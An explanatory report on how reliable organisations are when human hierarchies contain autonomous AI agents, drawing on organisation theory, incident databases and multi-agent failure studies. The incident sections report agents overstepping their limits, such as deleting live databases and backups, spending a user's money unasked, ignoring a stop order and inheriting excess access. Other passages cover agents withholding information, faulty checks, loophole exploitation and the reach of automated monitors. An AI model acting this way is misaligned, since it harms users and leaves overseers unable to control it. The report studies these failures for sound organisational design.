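# Reliability of organisations that combine formal hierarchy with autonomous AI agents

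## What a hybrid organisation is and what makes it reliable

In a hybrid organisation, people and AI agents are both assigned tasks within a single formal hierarchy. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions through tools such as a payment system or a price database. A formal hierarchy is a fixed order of ranks in which each level may instruct the level below and approve or overrule its decisions. Companies have had hierarchies for centuries and software for decades, but until recently the software did not choose its own actions.

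Large firms have moved fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The figures come from a McKinsey survey of May and June 2026 in which respondents described their own employers, and "scaling" can cover agents that help with coding as well as agents that handle refunds. The AI developer Anthropic is an extreme case. By its own count, it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Using agents is much more common than letting them make decisions alone. In a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries,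 only 10% of organisations let agents take decisions across several business functions without a person's agreement, according to Sostav's *Only 10% of companies let AI agents take decisions without a human* (in Russian).

### A retailer with agents

In a hypothetical online retailer, one group of AI agents handles refunds and another sets prices, each under a human team leader. Both leaders report to a department head. A risk office outside this chain of command sets limits and may halt any agent. A refund agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, checks that the goods were returned, decides the amount, pays it and writes to the customer. It may pay up to $100 on its own. The team leader approves larger refunds up to $1,000, and the department head approves anything above that.

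A handoff is the passing of a task, a result or control from one person or agent to another, such as when the agent passes a $400 claim to the team leader. A constraint is a limit that holds whatever the goal, such as the rule that no price may fall below cost.

The arrangement fits the narrow sense of hierarchy that the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a "boss" with a set of subordinate subsystems. According to Psych Safety's summary of the essay, Simon also warned that the formal chart exists only on paper and that the actual organisation has many other relations. A team leader who clicks through 300 approvals an hour keeps formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, but real authority, effective control over the outcome, has probably passed to the agent that drafted what the leader approves.

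Autonomy is how much an agent does between two points of human involvement, and it can be measured in time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives Anthropic's measurements for its programming agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Anthropic also grades its own research work on a six-level scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It was fully autonomous in none of the work measured.

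In the retailer described so far, agents work under people, but the retailer could also put an agent in the middle of the hierarchy. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe systems in which an orchestrator, an agent that allocates work, hands pieces of a task to other agents that plan, retrieve or verify. If a refund orchestrator ran twenty agents, no person would read most of the department's instructions. An agent can also direct people. If the refund agent tells a warehouse worker to open a returned parcel and photograph the contents, the worker needs to know whose instruction this is and whether it can be refused. Most organisation theory assumes that people both give and receive instructions, so it best fits the arrangement in which agents work under people.

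### What the ranks are for

Organisations have ranks largely because nobody can attend to everything. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on that lecture, highlights Simon's rule for designers that a new department or computer relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A refund agent meets this condition if it closes 95 of every 100 claims and escalates the other five with a line of explanation, but not if it sends the team leader a page of reasoning on every claim, even if every refund is correct.

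Jay Galbraith, an organisation theorist writing in the 1970s, built his account of structure on the same foundation. He defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. When that difference is small, rules are enough. Cases that no rule fits go up to a manager with a wider view, but if these exceptions become common, the manager develops a backlog. The organisation can then reduce the information it needs by allowing slack, such as longer deadlines, or by creating self-contained units that settle their own cases. It can also increase how much information it can process, through better reporting systems or direct contact between teams.

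Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 refund claims a day and 2% are exceptions that go to the team leader. Those 200 claims already make for a hard day. If a faulty batch of kettles raises the share to 6%, the leader gets 600. The agents can easily keep up, but the leader can't and starts to skim the claims.

Anthropic's internal monitoring follows Galbraith's pattern but escalates a much smaller share of cases. According to company figures reported in Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it is executed, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This reduces the amount staff have to review, but the ratios don't show whether those 50 transcripts are the ones that most need human review.

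More data does not resolve some exceptions. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, added to Galbraith's concept of uncertainty the concept of equivocality, in which people may have all the facts and still disagree about what they mean. For example, the department head and the risk office have to discuss whether a "50% off" label is misleading if the pricing agents raised the price last month. Because the retailer sorts its exceptions by a dollar threshold, this question will never reach them.

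Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker studied British firms, many of them in electronics, for *The Management of Innovation* (1961). They distinguished two forms of management. The mechanistic form, which suited stable conditions, has fixed duties, precise instructions and orders that flow down. In the organic form, which suited changing conditions, people redefine their tasks as they go, consult colleagues across the organisation and defer to whoever knows most.

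Agents seem at first to make an organisation more mechanistic. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argues in *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025), an MIT Sloan Management Review panel of experts on responsible AI, that agents need defined roles, permitted decisions and thresholds for escalation. Human staff have these too, but they are mostly unwritten, and workers and managers use their judgement to fill the gaps.

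Strictly enforced rules can still be revised. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let teams of software-writing agents propose rules after their work collided. Once a rule passed an approval step, code enforced it, and the team could later revise or retire it. In a separate test with frozen rules, new agents with no memory of the earlier work scored 25.4% on correct program behaviour when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they inherited the rules as text, and 41.2% when code also enforced them. The teams included no people, and software comes with automatic tests that a refund policy lacks, so the ranking of the three conditions probably carries over to a hybrid organisation better than the size of the differences does.

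### How agents differ from employees

On a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review, 69% agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches, and 25% disagreed. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, argued that new approaches are not needed because managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and stay accountable through clear boundaries and monitoring.

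Dias is right about unpredictability, but the boundaries and the monitoring were sized for people. This problem is clearest with copies of one agent. Suppose a new fraud trick has a 5% chance of fooling any given refund clerk. Among 40 clerks it fools two on average, and the other 38 may well raise the alarm. If 40 copies of one agent replace the clerks, the average over many tricks is still two, but each trick tends to work on nearly all the copies or on hardly any. This is only a tendency, because the same model can answer the same case differently on different runs. Errors that several people or agents are prone to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. People make them too, because of shared training or a bad manual, but among copies they are the norm.

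The speed of AI agents makes matters worse by tightening coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part of the organisation forces changes in others. For example, a pricing agent can reprice 50,000 products before the team leader has opened the first alert.

An agent also has no career, salary or promotion to lose. A clerk who approves a doubtful claim risks a reprimand, and the thought of it has some effect on the clerk even when nobody is watching. In Xian and colleagues' comparison of firms and agent systems, contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape employees' incentives, while a reward function, set in the system's design or in deployment, shapes those of agents. The retailer's managers can withhold an employee's bonus, but a supplier they have never met may control the agent's reward function.

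The supplier can also change the agent. If a new version of the model interprets "goodwill gesture" more generously than the old one, refunds rise overnight even though nobody at the retailer changed an instruction. An agent's good record is therefore evidence only about the version that produced it, whereas an employee's good record is still evidence about that employee next year. Few firms seem ready even for the most obvious change, a switch of AI provider. Sostav reports that 7% of firms in the Tata survey had a company-wide plan for keeping work going through one.

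### From a reliable agent to a reliable organisation

The reliability of an organisation is how consistently it achieves its purpose as a whole and within its limits, including when parts of it fail. It differs from effectiveness, which is how much the organisation achieves. A pricing team that raises profit by 8% in a typical quarter, but sells a product line below cost for a weekend every second year, is less reliable than a team that gains a steady 5%, though it may well be more effective.

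An organisation can also be more or less reliable than its parts. A refund agent that errs in 2% of cases does little harm if someone catches the errors before the money is paid out. Conversely, agents that all follow their instructions correctly can still produce a bad result together. Suppose the pricing agent is told to cut a kettle from $60 to $30 for a sale, while the refund agent is told to repay the usual list price when a customer has no receipt. Customers could then buy kettles for $30 and return them for $60, yet an audit of either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

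Even without such clashes, a process is less reliable the more steps it has. Suppose a refund takes 50 steps, counting every lookup, calculation, message and handoff, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently and any one failure spoils the case, only about 60% of refunds (0.99^50) will be handled correctly. To raise that to 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which means failing about once in 5,000 attempts.

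The 60% figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because it rests on the strong assumption that steps fail independently. If every step failed on the same 1% of cases, 99% of cases would be completed without a failure. The other assumption, that one failure spoils the case, is the one an organisation can change, because it can check work and redo it. The table keeps the 50 independent steps at 99% and assumes that checks never reject good work and that the agent repeats whatever a check rejects.

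| Arrangement | Cases that end correctly | Steps worked per case |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 50 |
| A check after every step catches 90% of errors | 95% | about 50 |
| One check at the end catches 90% of spoiled cases, and the agent starts again | 94% | about 78 |
| A check after every step catches only 45% of errors | 76% | about 50 |

A single check at the end requires 50% more work than fifty small ones, although it appears nearly as good. It also relies on the agent being able to undo everything, including a payment it has already made to the customer.

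Simon's 1962 essay illustrates the value of not starting over with a parable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus has to start the watch again each time. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, explains that Hora builds each watch from 111 subassemblies of ten pieces each and loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one. Course questions from MIT report the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's objection that the calculation is bogus, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. The correct calculation gives roughly 2,000 to one. The retailer's subassemblies would be saved stopping points, such as a confirmed order or a verified return, so that a failure at step 40 sends the case back to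 step 31.

Real agent teams show the same gap between good parts and a finished whole. In 360 runs by Du and colleagues, an agent working alone had the highest share of its code changes accepted, 86%. Yet it completed only 8.22% of the required groups of features in the main version of the program, while the eight-member team with enforceable rules completed 19.76%. That team used about twice as much computation, which may explain part of its advantage. A similar team without the rule-making process used only a quarter more computation than the lone agent and still completed 14.06%, though all three rates are too low to satisfy a customer.

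The last row of the table describes the situation a retailer can most easily end up in without noticing. The checker is a second copy of the refund agent's model and is assumed to share half its blind spots, so a check rated at 90% catches 45%. The copy misreads the same smudged receipts in the same way and passes them. This is a silent failure, one that gives no immediate signal that anything went wrong, because the team leader's screen shows a tick from the checker beside each of those refunds.

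## Where recorded failures occur

Researchers can study only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down, usually because the harm became public or because an experimenter was logging every step. When a faulty checker approves a refund it should have rejected, the error seldom enters any record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly known incidents in which an AI agent failed the people who used or encountered it.

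### The public record

The team at Carnegie Mellon University started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the tag "agentic" and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the press reports behind each record. They excluded 135 because the subject was not an agent, 52 because nothing had failed, and 68 because the harm did not arise in dealings between the agent and people, as in a dispute over training data.

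A random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search passed over contained 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two collections hold roughly 230 more cases, so the 695 are perhaps three quarters of those that qualify. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the categories are adequate even though the counts are incomplete.

Two of the authors built those categories by describing what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, then grouping and regrouping the descriptions over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. They also sorted the incidents by how autonomous the agent was. In 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent led while people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

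| Failure mode | What goes wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | | |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 224 | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
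| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Boundary violation | The agent does or reaches more than people delegated | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| **When something is wrong** | | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
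| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| **Over time** | | | | |
| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
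| Unhealthy dependency | People lean on the agent for support or judgement | 54 | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The percentages are shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. They add up to more than 100% because one incident can show several modes; the 695 incidents have 1,142 labels in total.

Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents, and their agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for level of autonomy. But the coders had also written the definitions, so outsiders working from the codebook alone might agree less often.

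### What changes as autonomy rises

All 12 failure modes appear at both levels of autonomy. Boundary violations make up the same share of failures at each level, but they cause different damage. A student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could discard it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

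Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how long an agent works between two points of human involvement. When the interval is short, a wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. As the interval grows, the agent itself acts on the answer, and people learn of the error from its effects. Undetected errors follow this pattern too. Deloitte Australia delivered a A$440,000 government report with fabricated references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. By contrast, the coding agent of the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

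The sharpest contrast in the table is in "no timely intervention", where 54 of 60 cases occurred at high autonomy. In one of them, a coding agent deleted the live database of the firm PocketOS and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds, which left a supervisor almost no time to stop it. Some of the contrast follows from the definitions, though, because a person who takes part in each contribution usually has a chance to step in.

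When agents lead, permissions also more often remain in place after they are no longer needed. The high-autonomy group includes the well-known cases in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze, and an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop. Some failures harm people who never dealt with the agent. One agent, while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not put them back.

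The two levels of autonomy are too coarse for the online retailer. A $400 refund that waits for the team leader's approval and an $80 refund that the agent pays alone would both count as high autonomy, so the study cannot show whether the approval helps. The incidents also date from 2016 to 2026, and most high-autonomy cases are recent, so comparing the two levels partly means comparing old products with new ones. The 242 high-autonomy cases are the better guide to a refund department, because many of the low-autonomy cases involve companion chatbots and voice assistants in people's homes.

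### Failures inside agent teams

The Carnegie Mellon study excludes incidents that occur entirely among agents unless the consequences reach people. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures within groups of agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind most current agents. The researchers tested ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer, as well as HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The seven systems ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families and worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

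Human experts derived the 14 failure modes of the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 150 traces, which are complete logs of single runs. The experts agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.88). An LLM then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces. The shares below come from the third version of the paper (October 2025), and each group's share is the sum of its modes' shares.

| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
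|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
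| Task verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Earlier versions gave different percentages, so *Maat* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for agent workflows, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes. The labelling is another reason not to rely on the decimals. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, compared several LLMs as judges of the same failed runs and found that they could disagree about the detailed cause. The judges had little evidence because faulty runs often finished without any error signal.

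The models in MAST are now old, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to three newer ones, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, were fairly harmless. With Gemini they appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Wrong checks distinguished the two much better. They appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini, against 83% and 43% for Kimi and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because approving a final answer counts as a wrong check only if the answer is wrong. Still, the comparison shows that the fault that decides the outcome need not be the most common one, so it can't be identified just from how common each fault is.

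*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and credentials, acted for a different person or organisation, and could learn what another agent held only by asking. Agents often didn't ask unless the task description told them that a colleague had something they needed. In a competition-law case, one agent listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. Lead agents also filed their work before the colleagues they had contacted replied, more often in larger teams.

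No agent in these runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files, access and records on trust. They made checks only where the procedure required them. This fits MAST's verification group, though many of these agents had competing interests, which agents working for a single retailer should not have. The runs are presented only as evidence that such failures occur, without rates.

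*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures of agent teams that had to estimate probabilities, two of which match MAST groups. In one of these, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In the other, later agents built a confident estimate on evidence that nobody had checked. In the third failure, the agents settled on a midpoint between their positions, and no single MAST mode described this well. So the types of failure largely recur in newer work, but none of that work confirms the 44–32–24 split.

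### Safe agents in an unsafe system

A retailer controls how all its agents are set up, which ought to make their failures easier to prevent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined this situation in a report of July 2025. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes that remain even when one organisation governs every agent:

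- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes an erratic mistake, and others pass it on and reinforce it.
- Communication failures: agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, as with the 40 copies of one refund agent.
- Conformity bias: agents back up each other's errors, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.
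- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
- Mixed motives: each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own and the joint result is worse for everyone. A refund agent and a fraud agent might each keep their queue short by sending doubtful claims to the other.

From this they conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One counterexample is enough to prove this, and the kettles that customers bought for $30 and returned for $60 are one. The refund agent's instruction was harmless until the pricing agent cut the price, which answers the possible objection that an agent which refunds more than the customer paid was never safe.

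Reid and colleagues did not measure how often safe agents combine badly. They offer their list as an aid to analysis and recommend testing in stages, from simulation to gradually wider use, with several assessment methods used together. They focus on interactions between agents but expect many of their techniques to work for teams that include people. This is plausible for communication failures but less obvious for conformity bias, because a team leader who distrusts the agents would change the result.

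### Are handoffs, authority and checks really the weak points?

MAST's individual failure modes are weaker evidence than its group names that failures gather where work changes hands, where authority ends and where somebody should be checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in AI systems, comes close to that general conclusion when it matches MAST's three groups to the specifications given to agents, the handoffs between them and the criteria for finished work.

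MAST classes 32% of failures as "misalignment between agents", but not all of these occur at handoffs. The largest mode in the group is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which doesn't require a second agent. The modes that clearly concern what passes between agents are not asking for clarification, restarting the conversation, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they make up about 12% of all failures. Nearly every mode in the Gradient Institute's list lies between agents, because the institute set out to find failures that single-agent analysis misses. The Carnegie Mellon team included only failures that arose between an agent and people. Because of these choices, neither source shows how common failures at boundaries are compared with failures elsewhere.

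It can also be unclear where a failure occurred. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, points out that a wrong tool call or an invented fact can travel through several rounds, making its origin hard to find. If the refund agent misreads a date and the payment agent then pays twice, one coder may correctly record a reading error and another may, also correctly, record a bad handoff.

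The studies differ sharply on how often agents exceed their authority. Boundary violations are 23% of all labels in the Carnegie Mellon study. MAST's nearest equivalent, disobeying the role specification, is 1.5%, and the gap stays wide even if some failures to follow the task specification belong with it. The Gradient Institute has no such mode. The most likely reason for the difference is the setting. Agents solving maths problems can't spend a customer's money or take a stranger's place on a waitlist, whereas newspapers report exactly those cases. "Boundary violation" is also a broad category, since it covers both the unwanted eggs and the altered headshot. The incident record is probably the better guide here for a hybrid organisation, because its agents can access money and other people's data.

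The evidence is strongest for weak checking, which appears in public incidents, in MAST and in newer experiments. But the record exaggerates its role too, because a failure that a check catches in time causes no harm and so rarely becomes an incident. Nearly every published incident therefore got past whatever checks existed. The comparison of failed and successful runs with newer models partly avoids this bias and still points to wrong checks.

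A coding scheme can also determine whether a type of failure appears in the results at all. The software collection *MASLab* (2025) classified the wrong outputs of one agent team, AgentVerse, running on a small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% were format errors, in which the team produced no final answer because an agent had not written its output in the required form. MAST has no mode for format errors, so its labellers would have had to classify the same runs as something else.

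### Why incidents do not give failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and incident records are a poor source for both. The number of published failures is roughly N × p × r, where N is the number of tasks, p the chance that a task fails and r the chance that a failure becomes public. The records contain only this product, so if it doubles in a year, agents may have become less reliable, companies may have used twice as many agents, or journalists may have become more interested in reporting failures.

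The chance r that a failure is reported also varies enormously between failures. Wang and colleagues warn that the public record probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, while failures that an organisation catches internally, or never notices, seldom appear. Suppose the retailer's agents handle 10,000 claims a day and get 2% wrong. They would make 73,000 wrong refunds a year, quite possibly without a single entry in any database. If an agent deleted the customer records once, it would be in the news that day. Someone relying only on the incident databases would therefore think deletion was the retailer's main problem.

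The 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents therefore don't show which way of working is safer. If every failure was equally likely to be publicised, and agents were given equal numbers of tasks at both levels, high-autonomy tasks failed about half as often as low-autonomy ones. If agents were instead given 100 low-autonomy tasks for every high-autonomy one, high-autonomy tasks failed about 53 times as often. The authors draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

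Experiments have a known number of runs, but researchers choose the tasks and decide what counts as failure. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues staged, a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, so the run would count as a success if only outcomes were recorded. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the dispute, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

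An organisation that wanted real rates would need a separate denominator for each kind of failure.

| Failure to measure | What to divide by |
|---|---|
| Boundary violations | Tasks delegated, counted separately for each level of autonomy |
| Handoff failures | Handoffs made |
| Failed stops | Attempts to stop an agent |
| Overextended authority | Permissions in force, multiplied by the days each one lasts |
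| Errors that a check misses | Wrong results that reached the check |

Agents log most of their actions, so a company could collect the first three with little effort. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in about 47,000 already has a denominator, but it counts the monitor's interventions, not the agents' failures. Outsiders have less data, and neither of the two incident collections has fields for the agent's autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result.

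The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because the company doesn't know how many wrong results reached the check. It can plant errors and see how many the check catches, or it can re-examine a random sample of work that passed. If the retailer's staff rechecked 500 approved refunds and found 10 wrong, they could estimate the error rate among approved refunds at about 2% and be fairly confident it was between 1% and 4%. The sample has to include small, routine refunds that nobody complained about.

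## How decisions are divided between people and agents

The way the retailer divides the decision between the agent and the team leader determines whether it pays a refund without anyone reviewing it or waits for a signature. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | In the refund department | If the team leader doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | The agent recommends an amount, and a clerk decides and makes the payment | No refund goes out |
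| The agent acts after approval | The agent prepares the payment and makes it once the leader clicks "approve" | No refund goes out |
| The agent acts unless stopped | The agent announces the payment and makes it an hour later unless the leader objects | The refund goes out |
| The agent acts and reports | The agent pays and lists the refund in an evening report | The refund has already gone out |

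The last column shows what happens when a leader is too busy to look. In the first two arrangements, claims pile up and customers complain, so somebody soon notices. In the other two, the agent carries on, and a wrong payment may go unnoticed.

A person makes the final decision both when an agent gives advice and when it prepares an action for approval, but approval requires less attention. A clerk who enters a payment on an agent's advice has to look at the order and the amount, while a leader who approves a prepared payment only has to click.

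One agent can work under several arrangements at once. The refund agent acts and reports on refunds up to $100 and needs approval for larger ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) goes further and assigns authority separately for each action, such as proposing, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning or escalating. The paper is about scientific work, but its list is useful for checking any agent's job description. The retailer, for example, has settled who may propose, execute and approve a refund, but not whether the agent may reassign a suspicious claim to the fraud team.

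Agents can also hold authority before a decision is made. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, counts interpreting and ranking information as delegated authority, along with planning, execution and coordinating other people's work. An agent that only advises, but picks which ten of the day's 200 exceptions the team leader sees first, already has considerable authority. So does an agent that draws up the options. If it offers the leader "refund $400" and "refund $350 plus a voucher", the leader may never think of asking for a photograph first. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) says of AI decision support that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

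### Aims and limits instead of methods

The four arrangements do not specify how much of the method the agent may choose. Armies address this question through mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and many Western armies now teach. The superior states the purpose, the intended result, the resources and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The subordinate may change the method without asking, because the superior is too far away to judge the situation and new orders would arrive too late.

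*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. A mission order for the pricing agent might be to sell the remaining 3,000 kettles by Friday, never below cost, and to report each evening. The retailer could also let the agent devise its own plan but require the team leader to sign it before any price changes.

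Mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the method to subordinates, works among officers partly because they have trained together and know what an order leaves out. A pricing agent without that background, told to sell 3,000 kettles without going below cost, might sell them all to a rival shop for a dollar above cost. This would achieve the aim and respect the limit, but most human managers would know not to do it.

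Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate follows without question. Current AI systems comply with nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents unchallenged. They propose building agents that query an ambiguous request even when they have permission to carry it out. Until agents do this reliably, a mission order for an agent needs more explicit limits than one for an officer, and each added limit removes some of the freedom that made the order attractive.

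### The overloaded manager

A manager who keeps the right to decide may still lack the information to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard economic model of this problem. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. The superior's best project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite gives him a private benefit b, such as perks, better career prospects or an easier job. If his favourite goes ahead, she receives αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests coincide.

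Both of them investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Either can raise the probability by working harder. There are then three outcomes:

- With probability E the superior is informed and picks her own favourite.
- With probability (1 − E)e only the subordinate is informed. The superior approves his proposal, because she might pick something worse by herself.
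- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither of them is informed, and they do nothing.

When the superior holds formal authority, the subordinate's real authority is (1 − E)e. Suppose the refund agent is well informed about 90% of the claims that need approval (e = 0.9). The team leader is informed about 80% of them on a quiet day (E = 0.8), but only 30% after the faulty batch of kettles (E = 0.3). The table sets B at 100 and leaves out the cost of her effort.

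| | Quiet day (E = 0.8) | Overloaded day (E = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The leader really decides | 80% | 30% |
| The agent really decides | 18% | 63% |
| Neither is informed | 2% | 7% |
| Value to the leader if α = 0.9 | 96 | 87 |
| Value to the leader if α = 0.3 | 85 | 49 |

The agent's real authority has more than tripled, though nobody changed the organisation chart or the approval limit. The resulting loss of value depends mainly on α. Overload is a modest problem when the agent's goals are close to the leader's, but it eliminates almost half the value when the agent is badly aligned.

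The model also implies that a manager will investigate less when her agent is good. An extra unit of E gains the superior B, but she loses the eαB she would have got by relying on the subordinate, so it is worth (1 − eα)B. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of B if the subordinate is informed half the time and 19% if he is informed 90% of the time. A team leader who stops reading a good agent's claims may therefore be using her time sensibly. The risk is that an update to the agent lowers e or α after she has stopped reading them.

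Aghion and Tirole say that, besides overload, urgent decisions and the need for several superiors to agree before they intervene shift real authority downwards. They point out that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A leader who first hears of a price change an hour before it takes effect is in much the same position.

### Where the assumptions about motive fail

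The part of the model that concerns information carries over well to agents. Its assumptions about motive mostly don't.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, investigating is a burden to the subordinate, and he does more of it when his proposal is less likely to be overruled. This is their main reason for giving away formal authority. But a refund agent looks up an order just as thoroughly whether or not the leader can overrule it, since its thoroughness depends on the model, the tools and the computing budget. Their other main reason, that authority makes a job more attractive to the person who takes it, doesn't apply to agents either. The remaining reasons to give an agent the final say are speed and saving the manager's time, which have to be weighed against the loss of control.

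Private benefit needs a different explanation, because α can be well below 1 even for an agent with no career to advance. Tomašev and colleagues describe designers who specify the wrong objective and systems that exploit loopholes in the right one. For example, a refund agent that its supplier trained on customer ratings might be too generous. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior could raise α through training, career design or rules that restrict the subordinate's choices, and the retailer can still use the last of these.

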